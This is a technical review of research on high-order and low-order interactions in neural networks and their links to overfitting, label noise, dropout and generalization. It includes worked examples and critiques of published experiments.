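Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels wrong. For each order, they averaged the absolute effect over all sets and training samples, then divided by the average difference between the network's scores on the full and fully masked inputs. Networks trained with more wrong labels usually had stronger high-order interactions.

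Most of the group's other studies add up the effects at each order instead of averaging them, which can give very different results for the same network. Suppose a network has ten input variables and every subset of them has an absolute effect of 0.02. The average would be 0.02 at every order, but the sum would be 0.2 at order one, 5.04 at order five and 0.02 at order ten. Because Zhou and colleagues averaged, the large number of middle-order subsets cannot explain their result.

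Their average combines correctly and wrongly labelled samples. If high-order strength were 1 on correct samples and 3 on wrong ones, 30% wrong labels would raise the average to 1.6, even if the network treated the correct samples exactly as before. Dividing by the score difference also complicates the comparison, because a network trained on contradictory labels may be less confident, and smaller score differences would increase the normalized strength at every order. Only a rise at high orders relative to low ones would show that the balance between them had changed.

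Zhou and colleagues also report that networks trained on fewer wrong labels learned low-order interactions faster. They judged this by how closely the first-order interactions at each epoch resembled the final ones. But a network trained on many wrong labels keeps changing late in training as it fits them, so its early interactions would resemble its final ones less even if it had learned the useful patterns just as quickly.

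Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), who were outside the group, found something similar on artificial data in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*. They generated 1,500 examples with 25 random input features. In one test the target was pure noise, so every effect the networks learned was spurious. In three others, the target combined noise with real effects of order one, two or three. Networks trained with little or no dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or internal units, overfitted severely by relying on high-order interactions.

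"High" here means order three, the highest order in that comparison. Lengerich and colleagues emphasize that the number of possible interactions grows quickly with order. Twenty-five features form 300 pairs and 2,300 triples, so a network has many more ways to fit noise with triples. They used decision trees of limited depth to imitate the network, and measured each order by the share of the output's variation that smaller sets of features could not explain. On networks trained to represent known functions, this method exaggerated high-order effects when the trees learned from only 100 examples, and became more accurate with 1,000 and 10,000.

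Timing may also contribute to the link between wrong labels and high-order interactions. *ChronoSelect* (2025) cites a finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks first learn simple patterns from correctly labelled examples and fit wrong labels later. Since high-order interactions also tend to appear late, a fairer comparison would match each wrongly labelled sample with a correctly labelled one that the network learned equally late.

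### A few mislabelled images

Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared individual samples, which avoids mixing correct and wrong labels in one average. They gave wrong labels to 0.17% of the training samples and trained LeNet, VGG-11 and VGG-13 on image datasets that included handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They then compared 100 mislabelled samples with 100 original ones. The networks used much higher-order interactions to classify the mislabelled samples.

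We can expect high-order interactions when a network fits noise. To fit one 7 labelled as a 1, the network needs an effect that is present on this image but absent from the thousands of other 7s. Suppose each patch looks the same to the network in half of the other 7s, independently of the other patches. A one-patch pattern would then appear in 3,000 of the 6,000 other 7s, but an eight-patch pattern would appear in only about 23. A single very unusual patch, such as one with a stray mark, would also be specific enough, so memorization does not always need high-order interactions.

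The choice of samples makes the result harder to interpret. Zhang, Lin and colleagues first trained a network on the correct labels, picked the samples it classified with the lowest confidence, and changed each label to the category the network ranked second. (Their appendix describes 100 such samples per category, which would be about 1.7% of the 60,000 digit images, but the stated 0.17% matches 100 images in total.) The mislabelled samples were therefore the most ambiguous images in the dataset, such as a badly written 4 that resembles a 9. The network might have used high-order interactions on them even with the correct labels.

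The new labels were also not arbitrary. If many ambiguous 4s are labelled 9, the network can learn part of the relabelling as a rule about how such digits look. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) acknowledges a related limitation of its measure of memorization. The measure assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an image's class. If that chance also depends on the individual image, the measure may count learnable patterns in the noise as memorization.

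Two controls would separate ambiguity from memorization. The first is to compute interactions on the same 100 images in a network trained on their correct labels. The second is to relabel 100 images chosen at random. If the orders were just as high in the first control, the wrong labels would not be the cause.

### Confusing samples

In later work, the group tried to identify the samples on which a network relies on overfitted interactions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues define these confusing samples as those on which high-order, mutually offsetting interactions emerge during overfitting. In practice, they use the average order mentioned earlier,

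Σ k·J(k) / Σ J(k),

where J(k) is the total positive and negative strength at order k. A sample with strengths of 6, 3 and 1 at orders one, two and five has an average order of 1.7. With strengths of 2, 2 and 6, it would be 3.6.

They compared confusing samples with hard samples, the ones with the highest average loss during training. To ensure that some samples were clearly hard, they relabelled three images from each of the classes 1 to 9 as class 0 in both CIFAR-10 and the digits dataset, 27 images per dataset. Most hard samples had many high-order interactions that offset one another, while easy samples had mainly low-order ones.

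The two groups overlapped only partially. Some hard samples had very few interactions of any kind. Some confusing samples received confident predictions because they also had many low-order interactions that did not cancel out.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also found that two networks with the same early layers had similar confusing samples even if their later layers had different initial parameters or their architectures differed (ResNet-56 and ResNet-32). They conclude that the early layers determine which samples are confusing.

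Some of this similarity may come from masking internal features, which also affected the earlier comparisons between networks. For ResNet-56, the researchers masked the output of the first nine convolutional layers, so two networks that share these layers receive identical masked features if training leaves the layers unchanged. Masking the photographs directly would make the comparison fairer. However, if the masks were still applied after the ninth layer when the networks shared only the first, this problem would not explain why their confusing samples were similar.

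All the comparisons of early layers used networks trained on adversarial examples. This training can change how stable high-order interactions are, so the results may not apply to ordinary networks. The comparisons also used test images, which the networks had never seen and so can't have memorized. A high average order on a test image must therefore have another cause. The image may trigger interactions that the network memorized from training images, or classifying it may require combining many of its parts. Error rates for confusing samples and for other samples would help to distinguish these cases, but the paper does not report them.

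### Why random effects form a spindle

Cheng and colleagues revised the claim about high orders in 2025. They propose that non-generalizable interactions have a spindle-shaped distribution across orders, like the interactions of an untrained network, while generalizable interactions have a decay-shaped distribution, strongest at order one and weaker at each higher order.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues derive the spindle as follows. Suppose that every effect is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. (The published formula has σ inside the square root, a slip that does not affect the shape.) With n variables there are C(n, k) sets of order k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from n. The expected strength at order k is therefore about

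0.8σ · C(n, k),

half of it positive and half negative.

For ten variables and σ = 0.1, this is 0.8 at order one, 20 at order five and 0.08 at order ten. Including OR interactions doubles every figure, so the shape of the distribution across orders stays the same.

The peak's position depends on the assumption that noise is equally strong at every order. If the noise comes from independent errors in the output scores, the variance of an effect doubles with each added variable, and the strength at order k is proportional to C(n, k)·2^(k/2). For ten variables, the peak then moves from order five to order six. If the errors on neighbouring masked inputs have a correlation of 0.9, as in one example from the discussion of stability, the peak moves to order three.

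Cheng and colleagues allow for a different peak by replacing n with αn, where α is an adjustable number. With ten variables and α = 0.6, the spindle has the same shape as it would for six variables and peaks at order three. They justify this by pointing out that not all variables interact in a trained network. With this adjustment, however, a peak away from order five does not count against the theory.

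### Three tests of the spindle

Cheng and colleagues first looked for the spindle during training. They compared each network's interactions at the end of the normal learning phase, before the loss gap grew, with those in the overfitting phase. At the end of normal learning, strength fell as order rose. The change during overfitting peaked at the middle orders in every network. (One network, BERT-Medium, started with mostly low-order interactions instead of the expected spindle, probably because it had already learned from a large body of text.)

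Their normalization makes a spindle more likely in this test. At each stage of training, they divided all strengths by the total first-order strength. The normalized first-order total is therefore always 1, even if the network learns many new first-order interactions. The table shows this with invented numbers.

| Order | Before | After | Increase | Increase after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
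| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The real increase gets smaller as order rises, but the normalized increase peaks at order two. Cheng and colleagues plot positive and negative effects separately, so shifts between the two could still show up at order one.

In the other two tests, Cheng and colleagues injected noise. One test added random numbers to the parameters of trained networks, and the other changed the input by a small step calculated from the network's gradient, a standard adversarial attack. They used ResNet-20, VGG-11 and VGG-16, and subtracted the interactions with noise from those without it. The differences formed a spindle in both tests, and the spindle grew as they added more noise.

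These tests do not depend on the normalization, but they measure how a network responds to a disturbance rather than what it stores when it memorizes a sample. Cheng and colleagues connect the two by arguing that an overfitted feature helps on very few samples and produces meaningless, noise-like activity on most others. This is plausible for samples the network has not memorized. On a memorized sample, the overfitted interactions produce the stored label, so there is less reason to expect them to look random.

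### Separating the two distributions

Cheng and colleagues also propose a way to estimate how much of a network's interaction strength belongs to each distribution. With ten variables, they have 20 totals to explain, one positive and one negative at each order. They model each total as a decay part plus a spindle part and choose four numbers that minimise the squared error:

- α sets the position of the spindle's peak.
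- β sets the height of the spindle.
- δ sets how strongly the decay part suppresses high orders.
- γ sets the overall size of the decay part.

The decay part takes a fully trained network's interactions and weakens them with the formula that Ren and colleagues derived for training under noise. That formula assumes that the noise variance doubles with each order, whereas the spindle part of the same fit assumes the same variance at every order.

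The combined curve matched the measured distributions closely. When Cheng and colleagues injected more noise, the spindle part grew and the decay part changed little. This shows that the method can recover added noise. It is weaker evidence that the decay part contains the interactions that generalize, because the fit uses no information about which interactions recur in new data.

The choice of δ can also determine the answer. At δ = 0, the decay part fits the fully trained network perfectly without a spindle, even if many of the interactions are overfitted. Cheng and colleagues say that a large enough δ removes the offsetting high-order interactions, but their stated condition, δ ≤ 0.001, allows zero.

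The baseline-model test could provide an independent check of the fit. The fit predicts what share of the strength at each order is generalizable, and Zhang and colleagues have already measured such shares for VGG-16. If the predicted and measured shares agreed across orders, that would better justify calling the two parts generalizable and non-generalizable.

### The amount of noise and its share

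The amount of noise can fall at high orders while its share of the total keeps rising. In the example below, the generalizable strength has a decay shape, starting at 64 and halving with each order. The noise has a spindle shape, equal to 0.1 times the number of sets at that order.

| Order | Generalizable strength | Noise | Share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 43% |
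| 5 | 4 | 25.2 | 86% |
| 7 | 1 | 12 | 92% |
| 9 | 0.25 | 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 44% |

Noise is greatest at order five, but its share keeps rising until order seven. Above order seven, the number of sets falls faster than the generalizable strength, so the share of noise falls too. There are ten sets of order nine and one of order ten, so the share would keep rising to order ten only if the generalizable strength fell by more than a factor of ten at the last step.

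In this example, an interaction of order ten is less likely to be noise than one of order five, so the decay and spindle model does not imply that the highest orders are the least reliable. Real networks may have very little generalizable strength at order ten, in which case the original ranking would hold.

### Cancellation as a second indicator

Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest another warning sign besides high order. They argue that if the positive and negative interactions of the same order nearly cancel out on a sample, the network may generalize poorly on it. Suppose two samples have only third-order interactions and a fully masked score of 0.

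| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | +3, +2 | +12, +8, −9, −6 |
| Output score | 5 | 5 |
| Total strength | 5 | 35 |
| Strength that cancels out | 0% | 86% |
| Typical change in score if each effect varies by 10% | 0.36 | 1.80 |

Both samples have the same order and the same log odds, which correspond to a probability of 0.993. But if the effects vary independently by 10%, sample B's score varies five times as much as the other's, a difference that can't be seen from the output alone.

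Random effects also cancel heavily. The net effect of m independent random effects is typically about 1/√m of their total strength, which is 32% for the ten sets of order one and 6% for the 252 sets of order five. Strong cancellation at a middle order is therefore consistent with noise. At order ten, however, there is only one AND interaction, so no other AND interaction of that order can cancel it. Any cut-off for cancellation would have to account for the number of interactions at each order.

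Cancellation can also be a correct response to mixed evidence. A review that calls a film "beautifully shot but painfully dull" contains real evidence for both a positive and a negative verdict, so a network that processes it correctly should have effects in both directions.

The link between cancellation and hard samples is partly arithmetic. All the interaction effects must add up to the difference between the scores for the full and the fully masked input. If this difference is close to zero, either the sample has few strong interactions or its positive and negative effects nearly balance. These are the two kinds of hard sample that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found, so cancellation may add little information beyond low confidence. They also left cancellation out of their measure of confusing samples because they rarely saw high-order interactions that did not offset each other. If high-order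 interactions nearly always cancel, cancellation provides little independent evidence.

A wrong label can also produce cancellation. Suppose a picture of a 7 is mislabeled as a 1, and the network's generalizable interactions give the label 1 a score of −4. To reach a score of +3, the network has to add memorized interactions worth +7. The negative effects are the reliable ones here, so treating the whole sample as overfitted would be misleading.

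### From memorized samples to memorized interactions

The label experiments suggest that a network often uses higher orders on samples it has memorized. To detect memorization, a user instead needs to know how often samples with high-order interactions are memorized. This frequency depends on how common memorized samples are.

Suppose that 90% of mislabelled samples and 5% of correctly labelled samples have a high average order. Among 100 samples of each kind, 95 would have a high average order, and 90 of those would be mislabelled, or 95%. Now apply the same rates to a training set of 60,000 images with 100 wrong labels. The test would flag 90 mislabelled images and 2,995 correctly labelled ones, so only about 3% of the flagged images would be mislabelled. With 30% wrong labels, the figure would be 89%. (The rates are invented, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues report average distributions,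 not how many samples exceed a given order.)

A network can memorize correct labels, so some of the 2,995 correctly labelled images might also be memorized. The calculation therefore measures how well high order detects wrong labels. Detecting memorization in general could be easier, but the experiments can't be used to estimate how much easier, because wrong labels are their only sign of memorization.

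Single interactions are harder to judge than samples because, even on a mislabelled image, some high-order interactions may generalize and oppose the wrong label. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that all interactions in the decay part generalize or that all those in the spindle part fail to.

Researchers could measure memorized interactions more directly by training pairs of networks from the same initial parameters on the same data in the same sequence, but giving one network in each pair a wrong label for one image. Differences between the two networks' interactions on that image would come from fitting the label. To measure ordinary memorization, researchers could keep all the labels correct and leave the image out of one network's training data. If the resulting differences made up most of the high-order strength on typical training images, high order would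 be a good sign of memorization. If they made up only a small part, most high-order interactions would need another explanation.

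## What happens when a network is trained to favour low or high orders?

Most comparisons of order and overfitting use networks trained in the usual way, so a common cause, such as long training, could explain both. A stronger test is to change the orders a network uses and see whether its generalization changes too. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren et al., 2021) adds training losses that change these orders. Dropout offers another test because it weakens high-order interactions the most. Penalizing high orders shrinks the loss gap, which may be partly because it makes the network less confident, but it has no consistent effect on accuracy.

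### Interactions between pairs

These experiments use the older multi-order interaction, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, applied to dropout. For two variables i and j and a context of m other visible variables, its formula is

I^(m)(i, j) = average over all S with |S| = m of [v(x_{S∪{i,j}}) − v(x_{S∪{i}}) − v(x_{S∪{j}}) + v(x_S)],

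where the context S contains neither i nor j.

The bracket adds up the AND effects of every set made up of i, j and zero or more members of S. In the three-variable example from the first section, the interaction between variables 1 and 2 is therefore 3 when variable 3 is masked and 7 when it is visible.

Averaging over contexts gives

I^(m)(i, j) = Σ from q = 0 to m of C(m, q) · A_q,

where A_q is the average AND effect of all sets that contain i, j and q other variables. The multi-order interaction of order m therefore combines AND interactions of orders two to m + 2. With ten variables and m = 4, the pair's own effect has a weight of 1, each third-order effect 0.5, each fourth-order effect 0.21 and each sixth-order effect only 0.01. With m = 8, they all have a weight of 1.

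*Technical Note* (2020) calls the measure a "mixture" of orders and proposes a purified version that keeps only the patterns with exactly m other variables. *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also counts the pair itself, so its order is m + 2. Neither change makes an order in this measure interchangeable with |S|.

### The middle-order bottleneck

Deng and colleagues averaged the absolute multi-order interaction over inputs and pairs of variables. In most of their networks, this average was high when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the variables were visible, and low when around 50% were. They call this the representation bottleneck. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding from image and tabular networks to vision transformers, language models and networks for 3D point clouds.

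The same scores can produce both this shape and the spindle-shaped distribution of AND interactions, which peaks at the middle orders, even though the two seem to conflict. The table shows what to expect if the output scores for ten variables are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1.

| Visible context m | Average size of the multi-order interaction | Highest AND order included (m + 2) | Total AND strength at that order |
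|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 2 | 72 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 4 | 670 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 6 | 1,340 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 8 | 574 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 10 | 26 |

The multi-order interaction averages over contexts before taking the absolute value. Random differences largely cancel across the 70 contexts of size four, but not at sizes zero and eight, which have only one context each. AND strength instead adds up absolute effects, so having many sets increases the total.

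Cancellation probably doesn't fully explain why the interactions measured in photographs are weaker when half the image is visible. In the 2021 experiments, Deng and colleagues sampled 100 contexts at each order, regardless of how many existed, so independent random scores would give about the same strength with 5% of the image visible as with 50%. Averaging the absolute values of the scores would show whether pairs interact less when half the image is visible or interact just as strongly but in different directions.

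Deng and colleagues explain the bottleneck with a similar cancellation during training. They divide each parameter update into parts, one for each pair and order. If the updates from different contexts are independent and average zero, the typical size of the part for order m is proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m).

With ten variables, the formula gives 9 at m = 0, 0.6 at m = 4 and 1 at m = 8. It matched the measured curves well, but only after the researchers replaced n with a smaller number, arguing that a network's internal features are redundant. As with the noise level in the theory of training dynamics, this adjustment makes a good match less surprising.

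### Penalties on chosen orders

To control the orders, Deng and colleagues compare the network's scores on two masked versions of an image. The larger version shows a share r₂ of the variables, and the smaller shows a share r₁ of them, all of which are also visible in the larger. The signal they use is

Δu = v(larger) − (r₂/r₁) · v(smaller).

If every variable contributed independently, the larger version's score would average r₂/r₁ times the smaller one's, with both measured relative to the fully masked score. Such contributions therefore cancel on average in Δu, leaving mainly the effect of interactions. One loss encourages these interactions by training the network to classify images from Δu alone. The other suppresses them by making any prediction from Δu as uncertain as possible.

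The low-order networks use the suppressing loss with r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 1. This loss is fully satisfied only if a class that leads another by 10 points on the full image leads by 7 when 30% of the patches are masked. The high-order networks use the same loss with r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 0.5. Here Δu is the score with half the image visible minus the fully masked score, so the loss trains the network to give no useful answer when half the image is missing.

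The table translates both penalties into AND interactions. It gives the average weight of an effect in Δu for an image with many patches.

| AND order | Weight in low-order training | Weight in high-order training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The penalties therefore favour low or high orders in the AND sense too, although neither has a sharp cut-off. High-order training also penalizes the effects of single variables, which are not interactions between variables. Because both penalties act on a total, a network could keep strong interactions that offset one another. Deng and colleagues measured the trained networks and found that the multi-order strength had moved in the intended direction.

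### Loss gaps and test accuracy

The 2025 study compares low-order, normal and high-order networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. In each cell below, the test loss is the sum of the reported training loss and loss gap.

| | Low-order | Normal | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.093 + 0.384 = 0.477 | 0.004 + 0.580 = 0.584 | 0.004 + 0.761 = 0.765 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.059 + 0.396 = 0.455 | 0.002 + 0.507 = 0.509 | 0.002 + 0.614 = 0.616 |
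| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.188 + 1.66 = 1.85 | 0.016 + 2.76 = 2.78 | 0.027 + 2.88 = 2.91 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.226 + 1.75 = 1.98 | 0.006 + 2.98 = 2.99 | 0.011 + 3.35 = 3.36 |

The loss gap was smallest in the low-order network and largest in the high-order network every time. The low-order networks also had the lowest test loss, which matters because a small gap alone does not show that a network predicts well. A network that gives ten classes equal probability on every image has a loss of 2.30 on both training and test data, so its gap is zero, but it is right only 10% of the time.

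For images, the table does not support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that high-order networks fit their training data best, because normal networks fitted equally well on CIFAR-10 and better on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, where the training losses were equal, the high-order networks had gaps 31% and 21% larger than the normal ones, so a closer fit to the training data can't explain the difference.

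The networks rank differently on accuracy. In the 2021 study, which used the same penalties, the high-order networks were the most accurate on CIFAR-10 with all three architectures.

| Test accuracy (%) | Low-order | Normal | Middle-order | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 86.97 | 88.52 | 86.65 | 88.68 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 89.99 | 90.50 | 90.29 | 90.84 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 89.74 | 90.61 | 90.03 | 90.79 |
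| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 58.68 | 56.00 | 53.88 | 56.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 55.60 | 56.16 | 55.84 | 55.36 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-19 | 55.04 | 52.56 | 53.36 | 53.28 |

On CIFAR-10, networks trained to favour high orders were at most 0.34 percentage points more accurate than normal networks. Deng and colleagues (2021) did not report how much accuracy varied between training runs, so this difference may be due to chance. Low-order training, however, raised accuracy by about 2.5 points in two of the three Tiny-ImageNet networks. The researchers concluded that networks did not need to use or avoid any particular order to classify well.

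In the 2025 study, Deng and colleagues also trained small networks on the census and TV news tables. On the TV news data, the low-order network's training and validation curves nearly overlapped. The high-order network reached almost 100% training accuracy, but its validation loss rose sharply. Even so, they describe the two networks' final test accuracies as surprisingly close. They see this as a balance between fitting the training data and generalizing from it.

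### Order or confidence?

If low-order networks have a lower test loss without being consistently more accurate, they are probably less confident when they are wrong. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet trained for low orders misclassified 13.0% of test images in the 2021 study, and the one trained for high orders misclassified 11.3%. If mistakes accounted for all the test loss in the 2025 study, the average loss per mistake would be about 3.7 for the low-order network and 6.8 for the high-order one. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 2.5% and 0.1% for the correct class. (This assumes that the networks in the two studies had similar error rates.)

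Changing a network's confidence can change its loss gap without changing its interaction orders. Suppose a two-class network assigns log odds of 6 to the correct class on every training example. On test data, it assigns the correct class log odds of 6 on 90% of examples and −6 on the other 10%, which it misclassifies. The table shows the effect of halving all its scores.

| | Original scores | Halved scores |
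|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| Test loss | 0.602 | 0.349 |
| Loss gap | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Test accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of interaction strength at each order | unchanged | unchanged |

The network makes the same decisions, and every interaction is half as strong, so the distribution over orders doesn't change. But the training loss rises and the loss gap falls, as they do from the normal to the low-order networks in the study.

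Researchers could test this explanation by rescaling each network's scores to minimise its loss on held-out data, a standard correction for overconfidence, and then comparing the loss gaps again. If the differences disappeared, confidence would explain the result better than order. Researchers could also stop training the normal network once its training loss matched the low-order network's, which would show how much of the smaller gap comes from fitting the data less closely.

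The masked images are another difference between the networks. Low-order training requires consistent answers when patches are missing, much like data augmentation, which expands a training set with altered copies of its images. Training a normal network on the same masked images with their correct labels would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra images. The published loss gaps for images also leave out the middle-order networks, so they can't show whether the gap grows steadily with order or whether any penalty on high orders would have the same effect.

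### Adversarial attacks and object structure

The 2025 study also reports accuracy under adversarial attack on the two tabular datasets.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | Low-order | Normal | Middle-order | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, five layers | 42.40 | 38.22 | 15.93 | 7.31 |
| Census, eight layers | 44.65 | 39.33 | 18.10 | 2.02 |
| TV news, five layers | 29.76 | 27.01 | 23.70 | 22.00 |
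| TV news, eight layers | 28.86 | 25.92 | 22.55 | 20.58 |

Accuracy falls as order rises on both datasets, and falls sharply on the census data. But both tasks have only two classes, so even the low-order networks did worse than random guessing. The same figures appear in the 2021 study, whose appendix describes different training settings. Its low-order networks were trained with one loss to encourage low orders and another to suppress high ones, each weighted ten times as heavily as in the image networks. The table therefore does not show how robust the low-order image networks would be. Deng and colleagues also caution that order does not fully determine robustness.

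High-order networks may also have an advantage in using the overall structure of an object. Deng and colleagues tested this by masking images in two ways. One masks patches at random, which breaks up the object, and the other masks the edges and keeps the centre intact. High-order networks were much more accurate with the centre intact than with random masking. Low-order networks showed little difference on CIFAR-10 and did better with random masking on Tiny-ImageNet.

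The edges of a photograph often contain only background, so the centre could be more useful for reasons unrelated to structure. Deng and colleagues therefore kept one intact region at a random position, and the high-order networks still showed a larger difference than the normal ones.

A more serious complication is that the test uses the same kind of masking as the training. The suppressing loss had already trained the high-order networks to give uninformative answers on randomly masked images, and the low-order networks to give consistent ones, so the test partly measures what the networks learned from that loss. Rearranging the patches of an image without masking any would better test whether the networks use object structure.

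### Dropout as a penalty on interactions

The inventors of dropout wanted to prevent units from depending too closely on one another. Lengerich and colleagues prove that dropout at rate p on the inputs multiplies the learning signal for an order-k interaction by (1 − p)^k, the probability that all k variables remain. With p = 0.2, this factor is 0.8 at order one, 0.33 at order five and 0.11 at order ten. The same formula applies to dropout inside the network, but there k counts internal units, each of which may depend on many inputs.

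They argue that this decay balances the growing number of possible interactions, but it does so only partly. With 25 variables, the number of possible sets peaks at orders 12 and 13, at about 5.2 million each. Multiplying by (1 − p)^k with p = 0.5 moves the peak to order eight, so many possible middle-order interactions remain.

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the multi-order interaction. If two units have a context of s other units and dropout leaves r of them active, the interaction includes only patterns that fit within those r. With s = 8 and r = 4, half of the patterns with one context unit survive, but only one in 70 of the patterns with four context units does. The proof that dropout weakens the interaction as a whole also assumes that most of its components have the same sign.

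That assumption fails for the rule "at least one of three variables is visible", where each pair has an AND effect of −1 and the triple has an effect of +1. The pair's interaction is 0 when the third variable is present and −1 when dropout removes it, so dropout makes the interaction stronger. The bottleneck also conflicts with the assumption, at least for image patches. If all the components had the same sign, the multi-order interaction could never shrink as the context grew, but Deng and colleagues found that it shrinks between small and medium contexts.

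Zhang and colleagues also found stronger interactions on overfitted samples, and proposed a loss that directly penalizes the overall strength of interaction between pairs, unlike the losses for specific orders. In their networks, most of this strength came from low-order components, which both dropout and the new loss suppressed. Their results are therefore better evidence about total interaction strength than about high orders in particular.

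*Game-Theoretic Gradient Control for Robust Neural Network Training* (2025) later interprets neurons as players that can either specialise together or work alone. Dropout makes specialising together riskier because a neuron's partners may be missing, which discourages fragile groups that fit peculiarities of the training data. This explains why dropout might reduce overfitting, but a group of neurons need not correspond to a high-order interaction among input variables.

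Experiments by Lengerich and colleagues on pure noise provide clearer evidence. Dropout reduced the spurious effects at every order, especially high ones. In networks with 128 units per layer instead of 32, dropout inside the network had little influence, but dropout on the inputs remained effective. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, had a much weaker influence on interactions. When weight decay was strong enough to affect them noticeably, training became unstable, and at the highest settings the networks gave the same output for every input.

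When the data are pure noise, every interaction a network learns is false, so removing any of them helps. To test dropout when some interactions are real, Lengerich and colleagues added k random features and an extra class to a collection of news documents. The extra class was the correct label whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.125 for k = 3, but accuracy differed little between rates. For k = 3, it was between 0.39 and 0.41 at every rate up to 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02.

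The result was clearer on New York bicycle-sharing data, which contain real interactions of orders two and three because demand depends on combinations of the hour, the day and the week. Networks generalized worse with high dropout rates than with low ones, and best with no dropout. More data would not solve this, because dropout on the inputs shrinks real interactions along with false ones, however many examples the network is trained on.

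## When is a high-order interaction right, or a low-order one wrong?

The higher-order interactions in the bicycle-sharing data were real, so their high order was not a sign of error. How common such exceptions are depends on what "reliable" means. A pattern can be stable, meaning that it survives small changes to the input; transferable, meaning that it recurs in new data of the same kind; or correct, meaning that it still gives the right answer when conditions change. A pattern can have one of these properties without the others, and its order does not necessarily indicate any of them.

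| Pattern | Order | Stable | Transfers | Correct in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water in the background means "seabird" | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| An odd number of four switches is on | up to 4 | no | yes | yes |
| A stray mark on one mislabelled 7 means "1" | 1 | yes | no | no |

The noise experiments measured stability, while the Jaccard and baseline-model tests measured transfer. None of them changed the conditions.

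### Parity and modular arithmetic

The switch rule in the table is parity. Someone who sees three of the four switches knows nothing about the answer, because the fourth can reverse it. Averaged over all inputs, no combination of effects below order four predicts the answer better than a constant. The same holds for more switches. Effects up to order seven account for none of the variation in a parity of eight, so a network restricted to low orders could never learn parity. By contrast, lower orders can approximate an AND of eight fairly well.

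The correct rule is also unstable, and a more stable rule would be wrong. If each of four switches has a 5% chance of flipping, the parity stays the same 83% of the time. With 20 switches, it stays the same only 56% of the time, little better than chance.

The measured order depends on the example as well as the rule, so a network can apply the same correct rule to two examples and show different orders. Suppose the rule is the parity of four switches, and masking a switch turns it off. When all four switches are on, parity has effects up to order four. When only one is on, masking the other three changes nothing, so there is a single effect of order one.

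In modular arithmetic, addition wraps around, as on a clock. With a modulus of 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13. Small networks trained on part of the addition table can fit all their training pairs early but start to answer unseen pairs correctly only much later, a delay researchers call grokking.

This change would not show up in the interaction order. If each number is one input variable, one number alone leaves all 97 answers equally likely, so the answer has to come from an interaction of order two, whether the network has memorized the pair or adds the numbers. Masking the plus sign as a third variable could raise the order to three, but it would do so for both networks.

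### False low-order patterns

In *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023) treat the preference for low orders as a defect. They write each function in the ±1 form and call the number of variables in a term its degree.

In their first experiment, the target had ten on-off inputs and five terms of equal size, one at each degree from one to five. They trained five-layer networks on 200 random examples and repeated this with different targets, samples and random seeds, for 125 runs in all. The networks learned the low-degree terms first and never properly learned the high-degree ones. They also learned low-degree terms that were not in the target. At degrees two and three, the error fell and then rose as these false terms grew, so the networks were overfitting at low degrees.

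There are 386 possible terms of degree four or less, counting the constant, and only 200 training examples, so a network can usually fit the examples exactly with a wrong mixture of these terms and without the fifth-degree term that belongs in the target. The errors would not appear as high-order AND interactions either, because a false third-degree term translates into AND effects of order three and below. This result fits poorly with the idea that overfitting begins at high orders, and better with the later view of Cheng and colleagues, whose adjustable spindle can peak at order three for ten variables.

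Missing data can make a low-order fit badly wrong. Suppose two variables each take the values +1 and −1, and the target is their product. The training data contain every combination except the one where both are +1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Target x₁x₂ | Low-order fit −1 − x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 (never seen) | +1 | −3 |

The fit has only first-order terms and matches the training data exactly, but on the missing combination its output has the wrong sign and three times the correct magnitude. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes this kind of substitution for any number of variables. When one combination of k variables never occurs, the lowest-degree fit can replace their product with another polynomial.

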